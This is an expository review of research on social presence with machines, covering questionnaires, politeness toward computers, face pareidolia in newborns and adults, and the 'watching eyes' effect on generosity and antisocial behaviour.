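# Why people attribute social presence to agents with merely human-like faces

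## What social presence is and how it is measured in machines

Social presence is the sense of being with another social being. Researchers coined the term in the 1970s for people talking over telephones and video links, and they now also apply it to robots, chatbots and animated characters. In *Development and validation of a robot social presence measurement dimension scale*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire about social robots, which are built to converse with people and keep them company. While the team was writing it, five users said that they paid attention to a robot only when it did something social that caught their eye, and that this made them feel they were with it. Another five said that the robots they met in daily life mostly had fixed facial expressions.

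Those users felt that a machine whose face hardly moved was company, but they attributed this to its behaviour and did not mention its face. It is therefore unclear what the face contributes, especially when it is minimal, meaning a few marks that people see as a face, such as two dots above a line. It is also unclear whether such marks are enough to make a machine feel like company, and whether people then treat it differently.

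### From telephones to robots

Short, Williams and Christie introduced social presence in 1976. The British Post Office had first funded their work to learn what its customers thought of different media. They defined social presence as "the degree of salience of the other person in the interaction", or how strongly that person stands out to you while you talk, and the resulting salience of the relationship. They regarded it as a property of the medium, highest in face-to-face talk and lowest in written text. To measure it, they had people rate each medium on pairs of opposites such as cold–warm and impersonal–personal.

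Researchers later shifted the concept of social presence from the medium to the user's experience, according to *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018). Short and colleagues had divided it into intimacy, the feeling of connectedness, and immediacy, the psychological distance between the speakers. Facial expressions were among the cues that conveyed both. Walther objected that people adapt to a medium with few cues and, given enough time, can become as intimate through text as in person. Later definitions accordingly describe social presence as the "sense of being with another", which depends on how easily one seems to gain access to the other's intelligence and intentions. Oh and colleagues distinguish it from telepresence, the feeling of being in the place that a medium depicts, and from self-presence, the feeling that a virtual body is one's own.

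Once social presence was defined as an experience of the user, the other party no longer had to be a person. The *Guide to the Networked Minds Social Presence Inventory v. 1.2* presents a widely used questionnaire for studying interaction with humans or with artificially intelligent agents, which are programs, devices or robots that act or converse under software control. Chen and colleagues say that a robot has social presence if people feel the same with it as they do with a real human, or something similar. That standard is hard for a face made of two dots and a line to meet. The older wording also covers feeling accompanied by a cat, even if that differs from what a person would feel with a human guest.

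Human-likeness, mind attribution and social responses are easy to mistake for social presence, but each can occur without any sense of company. Human-likeness is how closely an agent's appearance resembles a person's. A shop mannequin looks more human than most robots, but few shoppers feel that they are with it. Mind attribution is the judgement that the agent can think and act, or that it can feel. A chess player may believe that a program plans its moves and still feel alone at the board. A social response is behaviour towards the machine that follows rules people use with each other, such as politeness or concern for reputation. Many people thank a voice assistant out of habit.

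In three of the experiments that Oh and colleagues tabulate, making a figure more photographically realistic did not raise reported presence. According to *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* (2025), a critical Perspective article in *Frontiers in Psychology*, people also report presence with artificial agents that they typically see as able to act but not to feel.

Questionnaires sometimes mix social presence with anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, measured anthropomorphism partly by asking whether the conversation "felt like interacting with another social being", which is close to the textbook definition of social presence.

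### Politeness to a computer

Much of the research on social responses to machines descends from the "computers are social actors" (CASA) programme, which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues began in the early 1990s. It holds that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. For example, people give kinder answers to an interviewer who asks about their own performance than to a third party who asks about that interviewer. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass and colleagues, 1999) tested whether people extend this courtesy to computers. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them on 12 questions and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance on that computer, on an identical one in another room, or on paper. With ten students per condition, the teaching computer scored 5.6 on the combined index when it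 asked about itself and 4.5 when the other computer asked. The teaching computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I", so the students' politeness was not a response to a face.

The result has not lasted, at least for desktop computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants, who gave an average of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suspects that the original effect depended on novelty, but concedes that people today may assume that all computers share data, and so could have been polite in both. Researchers dispute why CASA effects occur. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites research on newer systems in which people's politeness towards AI declined during the interaction, and faster than it does between humans. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the CASA experiments typically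 consisted of one session with a computer that followed fixed rules, which leaves open how people respond to a chatbot that adapts to them over many sessions.

Politeness of this kind is a social response, but the ratings don't measure whether any student felt they were with someone. Researchers have to ask the students to find that out.

### Questionnaires

Sterna and Zibrek (2021), in *Psychology in Virtual Reality*, counted over 40 social presence questionnaires in use, most of them written for a single study and never validated. The Networked Minds inventory is an exception. Harms and Biocca (2004), in *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence*, reduced a pool of 100 statements to 36, each rated on a seven-point scale. Three of them give the flavour:

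- "(My partner's) presence was obvious to me" scores co-presence, the sense of not being alone.
- "I remained focused on (my partner) throughout our interaction" scores attention.
- "I could tell how (my partner) felt" scores emotional understanding.

The other dimensions are understanding of messages, and the influence that each partner's feelings and behaviour have on the other's. Every statement also has a counterpart with the roles reversed, such as "(My partner) noticed me". Respondents have to guess what a human partner perceived, but if the partner is a lamp with two painted eyes, anyone who agrees is attributing perception to the lamp, so the presence score includes a little mind attribution.

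Harms and Biocca tested the scale on 240 students, who each chatted for five minutes with a member of the research team posing as a fellow student. Some met in person, some used an instant messenger and some used a video call. Meeting in person scored higher than the two media on four of the six dimensions; co-presence, for instance, averaged 5.11 in person and 4.51 across the two media. Video did no better than text. Co-presence was 4.53 on video and 4.50 in text, and text scored higher for understanding messages and emotions. Harms and Biocca acknowledged that the scale might be too insensitive, or that the difference predicted by theory might not exist. Either way, a live human face and voice barely changed the co-presence score, so if a drawn face does not change it either, that is weak evidence that the drawn face has no effect.

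Chen and colleagues checked their 17-item robot questionnaire, which uses a five-point scale, on 494 people who had used social robots. One item asks whether person and robot "co-exist in the space of the present moment". Another reads "I was able to work with social robots to complete a job", so a competent robot scores higher on it whether or not users feel they are in its company. The team dropped the items about reading a robot's emotions, partly because users said the robots they knew showed so little emotion. The scale therefore omits the dimension that an expressive face would be most likely to affect.

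The wording of a questionnaire item can also favour agents with faces. *The Adaptation Paradox* includes the presence item "The chatbot's avatar or appearance helped create a sense of presence". Someone whose chatbot had no picture would have little to agree with, so a comparison that used this item would favour the version with a face even if people felt no more presence with it.

### Behaviour and bodily signals

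Because people may feel more or less than they report, many researchers also record how they behave. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of agents whose sound gives them a location in space, combined Networked Minds items with measures of how far participants turned their heads over the session and how directly they faced the agent. Other experiments record eye contact or how close people stand to a virtual character. Task performance could also serve as a measure, since the presence of others tends to improve performance on easy tasks and worsen it on hard ones, an effect called social facilitation.

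Giving and cooperation show whether people extend consideration to a machine when they must give something up to do so. Machines tend to receive less consideration than humans. *One size fits all?* applied a task that measures consideration between people to robots. Participants did not treat the robots as they treat humans, even after the researchers adapted the setting and materials.

Disclosure, or how much people reveal about themselves, is harder to interpret. People may confide in a machine because they trust it as a companion, but they may also do so because they feel that nobody is there to judge them. *It's only a computer* (2014) argued that people would fear disclosure less with a virtual human and do less to manage the impression they make, and the 2025 Perspective cites an experiment in which socially anxious people revealed more to a virtual character than to a real person.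 Either a rise or a fall in disclosure after a designer adds a face could therefore mean more social presence.

Bodily measures include heart rate, sweat and the stress hormone cortisol. Brain recordings can pick up the N170, an electrical response to faces that peaks about 170 milliseconds after one appears. In one experiment that the Perspective describes, gaze from an on-screen character produced a stronger N170 when participants believed a human controlled the character. This is good evidence that beliefs affect how the brain processes a face, but it does not establish that a strong N170 comes with a feeling of company.

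### How a face can change the score and nothing else

Suppose a clinic uses a tablet in its waiting room to ask 200 patients ten questions about their health habits. Half the patients see only text, while the other half also see a face made of two dots and a line above each question. Afterwards, the patients rate the tablet on the co-presence items. The average rating is 3.4 out of seven for the plain tablet and 4.1 for the one with the face. Yet both groups admit to the same number of bad habits, take the same time to answer and give the same amount when a request to donate to the clinic appears on the screen.

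These figures are invented, but the same scores could plausibly arise in several ways. The co-presence items include "I noticed (my partner)" and "(My partner) caught my attention". A drawing on an otherwise plain screen attracts the eye, so patients could truthfully agree with both items and raise the average without feeling accompanied. Some patients may have felt a slight sense of company that was too weak to change what they confessed or gave. Others may have guessed that the clinic was proud of the face and answered more favorably.

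Real studies have found a similar split when they varied who controls a character instead of whether it has a face. The 2025 Perspective cites two meta-analyses, from 2015 and 2023, that compared computer-controlled agents with avatars, which here means figures that a person controls. People reported more social presence with avatars, but their behaviour did not differ.

### What else the measures pick up

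*Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* mainly warns that many supposedly social measures also respond to non-social processes. Heart rate and cortisol rise when people perform in front of a virtual committee, but also during demanding tasks with no audience. In Cyberball, a ball-tossing game in which the other players stop throwing to the participant, the usual questionnaire is meant to measure threatened social needs. But a person who can only wait for the ball would be frustrated anyway, and one item is directly about frustration. One reanalysis found that the reported effects of Cyberball halve when that questionnaire is left out.

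The article gives arousal, frustration and aversion as examples of rival explanations. For minimal faces, attention is at least as serious a rival, since the Networked Minds inventory counts it as part of social presence. A blank device is a poor control because it lacks the marks as well as the face. A better control has the same two dots and line, arranged so that nobody sees a face. If both versions raise the score equally, the marks caused the increase, whether or not they formed a face. But a face may hold people's gaze longer than scrambled marks do, so an experimenter could add a blinking light as another control, adjusted until people look at it for as long as they look at the face. Any remaining difference in score between the light and the face would be hard to attribute to attention.

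The same reasoning applies to other measures. For personal distance, Sterna and Zibrek suggest comparing how far people stay from an agent with how far they stay from real obstacles, since people also walk around furniture. For Cyberball, the equivalent comparison would be a game that stops because of a technical fault, with no other players to blame.

Demand effects arise when participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. They may affect ratings more than behaviour, which is how the Perspective explains the difference between the two in the meta-analyses. Deception makes the problem worse. In 19 of the 20 studies in the 2023 meta-analysis, the researchers told some participants that a person was controlling what was in fact a program. Participants who did not believe this were in effect in the machine condition, and some may have given ratings as if they did. Few studies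 properly checked whether participants believed what they were told.

A study can also detect the social presence of the experimenters. An experimenter who is in the room but out of sight still influences people, and so does a recording that someone may watch later. A participant who is gentle with a smiling device may be thinking of the person who built it.

A study of minimal faces can avoid much of this because researchers don't need to pretend that a human is involved. Each participant can meet one version of the device, with no hint that others exist, and the device can log behaviour anonymously in ordinary use, as the Perspective recommends for service robots. Home use would also let researchers measure reactions over a longer period. Most experiments measure them within an hour, and first impressions of a machine may not last. In a study cited by Heyselaar, people talked with a chatbot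 over three weeks, and their ratings of its intimacy and likability fell with each conversation.

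## How people see a face in a few marks

People have to see a minimal face as a face before it can make a machine feel like company. They readily see faces even where nobody designed one, as in clouds, tree trunks and wall sockets. Researchers call this illusion face pareidolia.

*Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) distinguishes detecting a face from telling one face from another. People need fine detail to tell faces apart, but they can detect a face from only a coarse arrangement of two eyes above a mouth. Two dots above a line have that arrangement and almost no detail, so people can see a face in them without being able to tell whose it is.

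### The arrangement that counts

The basic pattern of a face is two dark areas side by side above a third, inside a roughly head-shaped outline. Kobylkov and Vallortigara list three properties that affect newborns' detection of faces: whether the marks are darker than their background, whether they are left-right symmetrical, and the shape of the outline. Adults can see a face without the outline. In *Early (N170) activation of face-specific cortex by face-like objects*, Hadjikhani, Kveraga and colleagues (2009) used photographs of objects whose parts resembled two eyes and a nose or mouth. Most of the objects lacked the oval shape of a head, but eight people judged that 96% of the objects looked like a face when upright.

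Turning such a picture upside down makes the face much harder to see, according to *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia* (2024). An inverted picture, such as a line above two dots, is therefore a simple control with the same marks but no obvious face. But inverting the picture also moves most of the marks from the top half to the bottom half, and newborns may be responding to that change.

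### What newborns follow with their eyes

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 babies at a median age of nine minutes. They moved a drawn face, two scrambled versions of it and a blank head shape past each baby. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow the face than the other three. The babies had hardly seen a real face, since the delivery staff and experimenters wore partial masks.

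Psychologists largely ignored this result for over a decade, perhaps because one-month-olds in other studies showed no preference for faces. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, describe an attempt to repeat it with 24 babies, on average 37 minutes old. Each baby lay on the experimenter's lap under a large protractor. The experimenter, who could see only the back of each picture, moved it sideways at about five degrees per second. The babies turned their eyes an average of 48 degrees to follow the face, 40 degrees for a scrambled face and 21 degrees for a blank. Adding scrambled features to the blank therefore increased the turn by 19 degrees, while arranging them as a face added only eight more.

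In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) tested another 41 newborns at a different hospital to find out which aspects of the face mattered. These babies saw a drawn face, a face with its features in the wrong places, three dark squares where the eyes and mouth would be, and the same squares upside down. They followed the drawn face further than the misplaced features or the inverted squares. How far they followed the upright squares did not differ reliably from how far they followed either the drawn face or the inverted squares.

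Morton and Johnson concluded that babies are born with a mechanism, which they named CONSPEC, that turns their gaze towards faces. They suggested that three high-contrast blobs in the right places might be enough to trigger it. The squares are the closest thing in these experiments to a minimal face, but the evidence that they are enough is weak. It rests on a test that found no clear difference between the squares and the full drawing, but also found no clear difference when the squares were upside down.

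The preference soon fades. When the team sat older babies in a slowly rotating chair, those aged 23 to 30 days turned further to follow a face than a scrambled face, but those aged 34 to 43 days did not. At ten weeks, babies looked longer at a drawn face straight in front of them, which Morton and Johnson attribute to a second process that learns from experience. By five months, a drawn face held their attention better than a scrambled one only if its features moved. Adults who see a face in two dots and a line may therefore not be using the same mechanism as newborns, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara say there is no direct evidence that they are.

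### Faces or top-heavy patterns

A drawn face has more marks in its top half than in its bottom half. *Can a non-specific bias toward top-heavy patterns explain newborns' face preference?* (Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion, 2004) tested newborns with photographs of natural and scrambled faces, and concluded that newborns prefer top-heavy patterns in general. This may be because the part of the retina that sees the upper visual field is more sensitive. *Congruency as a Nonspecific Perceptual Property Contributing to Newborns' Face Preference* (Macchi Cassia, Valenza and colleagues, 2008) added a second general property, congruency. A pattern is congruent if it has more inner marks where its outline is wider. In patterns that did not look like faces, congruency attracted newborns as strongly as a face-like arrangement did.

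Kobylkov and Vallortigara doubt that such general preferences are the whole explanation. They cite an electroencephalography (EEG) study that recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of babies one to four days old. The babies' brains responded selectively to a face-like pattern and showed no general bias towards top-heavy patterns. In young chicks that had never seen a face, neurons responded strongly to a face-like pattern and much less to inverted or asymmetrical versions. Kobylkov and Vallortigara add that a purely sensory explanation would need separate filters for several properties, including contrast and symmetry. A system with enough of these filters would be hard to tell from a face detector.

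An older experiment by Kleiner, which Morton and Johnson describe, also suggests that newborns respond to structure. Kleiner made a pattern with the same amount of contrast at each scale as a drawn face, but arranged like a lattice. Newborns spent 69% of their looking time on the face. However, a checkerboard designed to suit newborn eyesight attracted them far more than a drawn face did.

A newborn's bias toward top-heavy patterns could find faces about as well as a dedicated face detector, because few other things a newborn sees up close have two dark areas above a third. Either mechanism would also respond to two dots above a line, since that pattern is both top-heavy and face-like.

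Newer work has not settled the matter. *Fetuses show preference for face-like patterns* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on experiments in which researchers projected lights through the uterine wall. Fetuses turned more towards a face-like arrangement than towards the same lights inverted, but a bias towards top-heavy patterns would predict that too. According to *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* (Rekow, Arya and colleagues, 2026), research on how selectively the brain responds to faces in the first four months has given mixed results, especially when the pictures change quickly.

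### From face to object in a quarter of a second

When an adult sees a face in a wall socket, the arrangement of the holes may have triggered face detection directly, or the person may have recognised the socket first and then noticed the resemblance. The second route should take longer, so researchers have tried to tell the two apart by timing the brain's response.

Hadjikhani and colleagues used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. They recorded nine people, but movement spoiled the data from two. The participants watched for upside-down faces in a series of photographs that also included upright faces, face-like objects and ordinary objects. The team looked at the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. At about 130 milliseconds, it responded only to real faces. At 165 milliseconds, around the time of the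 N170, it responded similarly to real faces and face-like objects, and differently to ordinary objects. This is early enough to count against the idea that people reinterpret the objects as faces only at a late stage, but seven people are too few to establish that the responses to real and illusory faces were equal.

In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) used pictures of 32 human faces, 32 objects with illusory faces and 32 matched objects of the same kinds without them. People rated how easily they could see a face in the pictures on a scale from 0 to 10, and the illusory faces averaged 6.3 and the matched objects 0.7. Another 22 people then saw each picture for a fifth of a second while MEG recorded their brain activity. The researchers trained a program to tell from the recordings which kind of picture a person was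 seeing, and tested it on pictures it had not been trained on. The program separated illusory faces from matched objects best about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when its success with human faces also reached a first peak.

At 160 milliseconds, illusory faces produced brain activity more like that for human faces than the matched objects did. By about 250 milliseconds, this activity had become like that for ordinary objects. Wardle and colleagues point out that people go on seeing the face even after the brain's response has become mostly object-like.

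Robinson, Stuart and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates reveal separate stages of spontaneous face perception*, connected these two stages to what people do with the pictures. They used 300 images and gave different groups different tasks:

- Asked to pick the odd one out of three pictures, 338 students treated illusory faces as a group of their own, between human faces and objects.
- Asked how easily they could see a face, 20 people gave illusory faces an average of 6.9 out of 10.
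- Asked to decide quickly between "face" and "object", 22 people called illusory faces "face" only 10% of the time, compared with 6% for ordinary objects and 86% for human faces.

The team also recorded EEG from 20 people who saw the same images. Activity between 90 and 130 milliseconds matched the odd-one-out choices and the ratings, while activity between 150 and 210 milliseconds best matched the quick decisions. The change to an object-like response thus came earlier than in the 2020 study, where activity was still face-like at 160 milliseconds. The studies used different recording methods and showed the pictures at different speeds, so the order of the stages is more certain than their timing.

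Scalp recordings can only estimate where in the brain a response comes from. In *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025) recorded directly from electrodes that surgeons had placed inside the brains of 44 people with epilepsy to locate their seizures. The patients saw six pictures a second, and every sixth was either a human face or a face-like object. Of the 182 recording sites that responded selectively to face-like objects, 162 (89%) also responded selectively to human faces. At these shared sites, the response to face-like objects was only 27% as large as the response to human faces, but it also began early. Only 22% of the sites selective for human faces responded selectively to face-like objects. An illusory face therefore seems to weakly engage part of the system for real faces.

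However, a larger response does not necessarily mean that something looks more human. *Do We View Robots as We Do Ourselves?* (2025) found that robot faces evoked a larger N170 than human faces, which may be partly because the robot faces were novel.

### Why a detector should err towards faces

Wardle and colleagues suggest that face detection favours sensitivity over selectivity, so people miss few faces but more often see faces that aren't there. The usual explanation is evolutionary. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Gender differences in face pareidolia*, argue that the benefits of finding faces quickly outweigh the drawbacks of mistaking objects for them. Hadjikhani and colleagues quote David Navon's example of an early human who sees two glowing dots in a dark bush and mistakes a predator's eyes for fireflies.

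The argument is easy to state mathematically. Let *p* be the probability that the dots belong to a face, *M* the cost of missing a face and *F* the cost of a false alarm, and assume that correct answers cost nothing. Answering "face" then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and answering "no face" has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. "Face" is the cheaper answer when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

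*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose running away for nothing does 1 unit of harm, ignoring a predator does 50, and the dots are eyes one time in 20. Over 100 such nights, someone who always runs will flee from fireflies 95 times, for 95 units of harm, while someone who never runs will ignore five predators, for 250. Running is better, even though 95% of the alarms are false. With these values, it is best to see a face whenever the probability that the dots are eyes is above 1/51, or about 2%. If ignoring a predator did only 10 units of harm, the threshold would rise to 1/11, or about 9%. Never running would then do 50 units of harm, less than the 95 from always running, so it would be better to ignore the dots.

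A sensitive detector is more useful when its mistakes are corrected quickly. If the person recognises the fireflies a fraction of a second after the first alarm, they only flinch instead of running. If *F* falls to 0.5 while *M* stays at 50, the threshold drops to about 1%. This would suit a brain that first responds as if to a face and then recognises the object.

The formula gives the best policy for given levels of harm from each kind of error, but nobody knows what those levels were for early humans. A large enough *M* can justify almost any rate of false alarms, so seeing faces in clouds is weak evidence for the evolutionary story. The argument also does not show that the bias is innate, because a child who learned that faces matter could end up with the same threshold. Evidence from other species is mixed. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises prefer face-like patterns, and Wardle and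 colleagues cite evidence of face pareidolia in macaques, but Cerrahoğlu and colleagues think recent work points to an illusion specific to humans. How strongly illusory faces draw attention is also uncertain. In *Attentional capture by real and illusory faces*, Miti, Ciaramidaro and colleagues (2025) failed to replicate earlier findings that real and illusory faces capture attention even when they are irrelevant to the task.

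Even if the evolutionary story is right, it explains only why people would quickly detect a face. Someone who mistakes fireflies for a predator has a reason to run, but no reason to feel friendly towards the fireflies or to keep believing they are a predator after a second look.

### Detecting a face without feeling company

The brain can respond to a face that a person does not report seeing. In *Early ERPs dissociate subjectively nonconscious low- and high-level face processing* (2025), 40 people saw faces and scrambled faces for 17 milliseconds. In some trials, another image followed immediately to mask them. Even when participants gave the lowest possible awareness rating, the N170 brain response differed between faces and scrambled faces, though less than when they saw the images consciously. People can hardly feel they are with someone whose face they are unaware of, so this response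 can occur without social presence.

Morton and Johnson were similarly cautious about newborns. A baby can follow a face-like pattern further than a scrambled one without knowing what a face means. According to *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (2023), people are also sensitive from birth to the way something moves, which is a second, independent sign of a social being. A wall socket looks somewhat like a face but never moves, and someone can see it every day for years without feeling that anyone else is in the room.

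## Eyes and the sense of being watched

People can tell from a pair of eyes whether someone is looking at them, and they tend to behave better when someone is. In the 2000s, researchers began to report that even pictures of eyes made people more generous, including people who knew their choices were anonymous. If this "watching-eyes effect" is real, a machine with two eye-like marks could change how people behave without doing anything.

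The usual explanation has four steps:

- People detect the eyes, even in a crude drawing.
- The eyes make them feel watched.
- Feeling watched makes them more concerned about their reputation.
- That concern makes them more generous.

Each step could fail while the others hold. Most people can see the portrait on a banknote without feeling watched. Shoppers may feel that a security guard is watching them but not care what the guard thinks, and someone who cares about their reputation may not expect giving money away to improve it.

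*Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) describes a theory in which eyes capture attention, then make people think about themselves and so about how others judge them. All of this supposedly happens without awareness, which makes the theory hard to test. If people say they did not feel watched, a supporter can reply that the feeling was unconscious.

### The first experiments

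Most of the evidence comes from the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to share with a second player, who has no say. *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images* (Raihani and Bshary, 2012) cites an average gift of about 28%, whereas a purely selfish dictator would give nothing.

In *Nobody's watching?*, Haley and Fessler (2005) ran five versions of this game with 124 people. Some participants sat at computers that showed stylised eyes, and some wore earmuffs that muffled the sound of other people. The earmuffs made no significant difference, but almost twice as many people gave money when the screen showed eyes. According to Dear and colleagues, subtle eyes increased giving by 31%, and eyes that were easier to see increased it by 55%.

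Terence Burnham and Brian Hare (2007) ran an experiment with a robot's face. According to Reason magazine, they recruited 96 Harvard Business School students to play a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, every player had ten tokens, worth 20 cents each, and could keep them or put them in a shared account. The experimenters doubled the tokens in the account and divided them equally among the four players. If everyone contributed all ten tokens, each player would end the round with 20, but a player who kept all ten while the others contributed theirs would end with 25.

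Half the students saw a picture of Kismet, a robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that looks obviously mechanical apart from its eyes. They contributed 29% more than students who played without Kismet. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the eyes from the effect of the rest of the robot. It also doesn't show how the students would have behaved with Kismet in the room, since they only saw a picture.

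The experiment closest to a minimal face used only three dots. In *Minimal social cues in the dictator game*, Rigdon, Ishii and colleagues (2009) showed dictators the dots in either a face-like or a neutral pattern before they decided how much to give. Because both groups saw three dots, the marks alone could not explain a difference in giving. The face-like pattern increased giving even though the dictators' choices were completely anonymous, but the men accounted for the whole increase. In the 2008 working paper, Rigdon and colleagues also report that men who saw the face-like dots gave twice as much as women did.

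Rigdon's experiment with dots is the best evidence that a minimal face can change behaviour towards other people, but it is fragile. Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013), in *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game*, report that among Rigdon's 113 participants, the dots raised the share of people who gave something but not the average gift. They suggest that the women may have been unaffected because they already gave more than the men and had less room to increase their giving. But neither Haley and Fessler nor Nettle's team found that eyes affected men and women differently. Testing men and women separately also raises the probability of at least one false positive from the usual 5% to about 10% (1 − 0.95²) if there is no real effect in either group.

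### More givers, but no more money

Nettle and colleagues ran their own dictator game with 118 students at Newcastle University. Each student sat behind a curtain with £5 in coins and two envelopes, one for money to keep and one for money to give to a random student. Posters on the walls asked people not to eat or drink, and displayed either a pair of eyes or the university's logo. Of the students who sat near the eyes, 80% gave something, compared with 63% of those who sat near the logo. However, givers gave less on average with the eyes, £1.98 compared with £2.44. Multiplying the share of givers by the average gift gives about £1.58 per student with the eyes and £1.54 with the logo, so the recipients were hardly better off.

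The eyes seem to have made students behave more alike. Fewer students gave nothing when they saw eyes than when they saw the logo. Only 9% gave more than half their money, compared with 22% of those who saw the logo, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Haley and Fessler's data had also varied less when people saw eyes. Nettle and colleagues concluded that eyes may push people towards normal behaviour instead of making them more generous.

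In a combined analysis of all seven dictator game studies published at the time, covering 887 people, images of eyes did not reliably raise the average gift, but they multiplied the odds of giving something by 1.39. If 63% of people would otherwise give, this would raise the share to about 70%.

Other teams found neither effect. Raihani and Bshary recruited 388 dictators from 46 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each $0.50 to divide. The average gift was $0.15 with a picture of eyes, $0.16 with a black square, $0.17 with no picture and $0.19 with a picture of flowers. Gifts with eyes did not differ significantly from gifts with the square or no picture, but flowers raised giving. An experimenter who had compared eyes only with flowers, as some studies do, might have concluded that eyes reduce giving.

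Raihani and Bshary suggest that their participants ignored the eyes because they were at their own computers and felt truly anonymous. In a laboratory, other people are usually nearby, so a picture of eyes might remind participants that someone could really be watching. This explanation is reasonable, but Matsugasaki, Tsukamoto and Ohtsubo (2015), in *Two Failed Replications of the Watching Eyes Effect*, found no significant effect even with participants who handled real coins. Each participant had seven 100-yen coins to divide with the next person. In one study, they sat in front of a poster of eyes or a geometric pattern. In the other, the eyes or pattern appeared on the envelopes for the coins. Neither the number of coins given nor the share of people who gave any differed significantly between the eyes and the pattern.

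Another suggestion is that people stop responding to eyes once they get used to them. To avoid this, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues revealed the eyes only just before the decision in *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (2021). An earlier study co-written by Sparks had found an effect with brief exposure. The team preregistered its predictions and gave 355 students 10 Canadian dollars each to divide. Some saw eyes, some saw a blank background, and some wore numbered lanyards and knew that everyone in the session would see their decision on a board. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they gave.

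Public decisions made no difference either, which is odd because the researchers expected real observation to work better than pictures. Many students were already giving half, which may have left little room for an increase. The average across all conditions was $4.06, and over half the students who decided in private gave at least $5. If real observers could not raise giving in this experiment, the lack of an effect from pictures of eyes is weaker evidence that such pictures don't work.

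### Why the meta-analyses disagree

By 2017, Northover and colleagues had run two larger meta-analyses of generosity, which Northover summarized for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. One compared the amounts people gave, using 26 experiments with 2,732 participants. The other compared the share of people who gave anything, using 27 experiments with 19,512 participants. Neither found a significant effect of eyes, so the effect that Nettle and colleagues had found on the share of givers did not appear in the larger set of experiments.

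Northover acknowledges that the analyses did not test whether eyes have an effect only under certain conditions. Researchers had proposed many such conditions, but they differed from study to study. For example, one paper reported an effect when few people were around, and another reported one when many were. Some of these conditions may matter, but researchers who test enough of them will also find some that seem to matter only by chance.

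Two years later, Dear and colleagues combined 15 experiments, with 2,035 participants in total, on antisocial behaviour such as littering, cheating and bicycle theft. They found that eyes reduced the risk of such behaviour by 35%. If 20 in every 100 people would normally drop litter, about 13 would with eyes present.

Both results could be correct, because the two teams studied different behaviour. Dear and colleagues argue that theft reliably damages a reputation, while generosity does not reliably improve one. They cite experiments by Klein and Epley in which participants judged a fictional man who had paid for a charity concert ticket. Participants thought him less warm if he paid less than the suggested amount, but no warmer if he paid more. Someone who feels watched would then have a good reason not to steal, but little reason to give a stranger $4 instead of $3.

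The studies also differ in setting. Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, objects that the meta-analysis of generosity deliberately covered only certain kinds of study. Nettle thinks the effect may be real in some everyday settings, even though it has proved "more fragile and transitory" in economic games. *Reputation reminders* describes one of the best-known field studies, in which people were more likely to pay into a university's honesty box for coffee and milk when a picture of a face, rather than a plant, hung nearby. Dear and colleagues left this study out too, because it did not record how many people paid, so they could not tell whether the eyes had stopped people from taking drinks for free or had made those who already paid more generous.

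A third possibility is that the 35% is too high. The experiments averaged only 136 participants, and small experiments are more likely to be published if they happen to produce a large effect. Dear and colleagues looked for unpublished work and included one such study, but they could not have found everything. They also note that public bodies already widely use pictures of eyes against crime, so an overestimate would have practical consequences.

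The newest of these analyses, *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), supports a small effect. It combined 216 results from 91 articles on generosity, antisocial behaviour, moral judgement and other outcomes. Eyes shifted the average level of behaviour by 0.117 standard deviations. Gifts in Rotella's experiment had a standard deviation of $2.00, so this effect would change the average gift by about 23 cents out of $10. For yes-or-no behaviour, eyes multiplied the odds by about 1.26, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 56%.

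The size of the effect did not vary significantly with the type of behaviour, the proportion of men and women, the type of picture or how long people saw it. Dear and colleagues would predict a difference between types of behaviour. The results also count against the idea that pictures of eyes affect mainly men or work only when people see them briefly, although such comparisons can easily miss real differences.

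An effect this small would also explain many of the failed replications. An experimenter would need about 1,150 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.117 standard deviations. With 100 in each, the chance is only about 13%. Rotella's team calculated that their sample had a 95% chance of detecting the effect they were trying to replicate, but they assumed the much larger effect size reported in an earlier study. Most of the dictator game experiments were therefore too small to confirm or rule out an effect as small as Wang and colleagues estimate. For the same reason, the large effects in the earliest experiments were probably overestimates.

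### Whether people feel watched

Even a reliable effect on behaviour would not establish that people feel watched, and many experimenters never ask. Rotella and colleagues asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone was watching how much they gave. Students who had seen eyes averaged 2.39, compared with 2.74 for those who had seen a blank background and 3.64 for those who decided in public. The eyes group therefore felt slightly less watched than the blank-background group, though the difference was not significant. The students answered several minutes after seeing the eyes, so a brief feeling could have faded. Nettle's students also felt about equally anonymous with both kinds of poster, although the eyes had changed how many of them gave.

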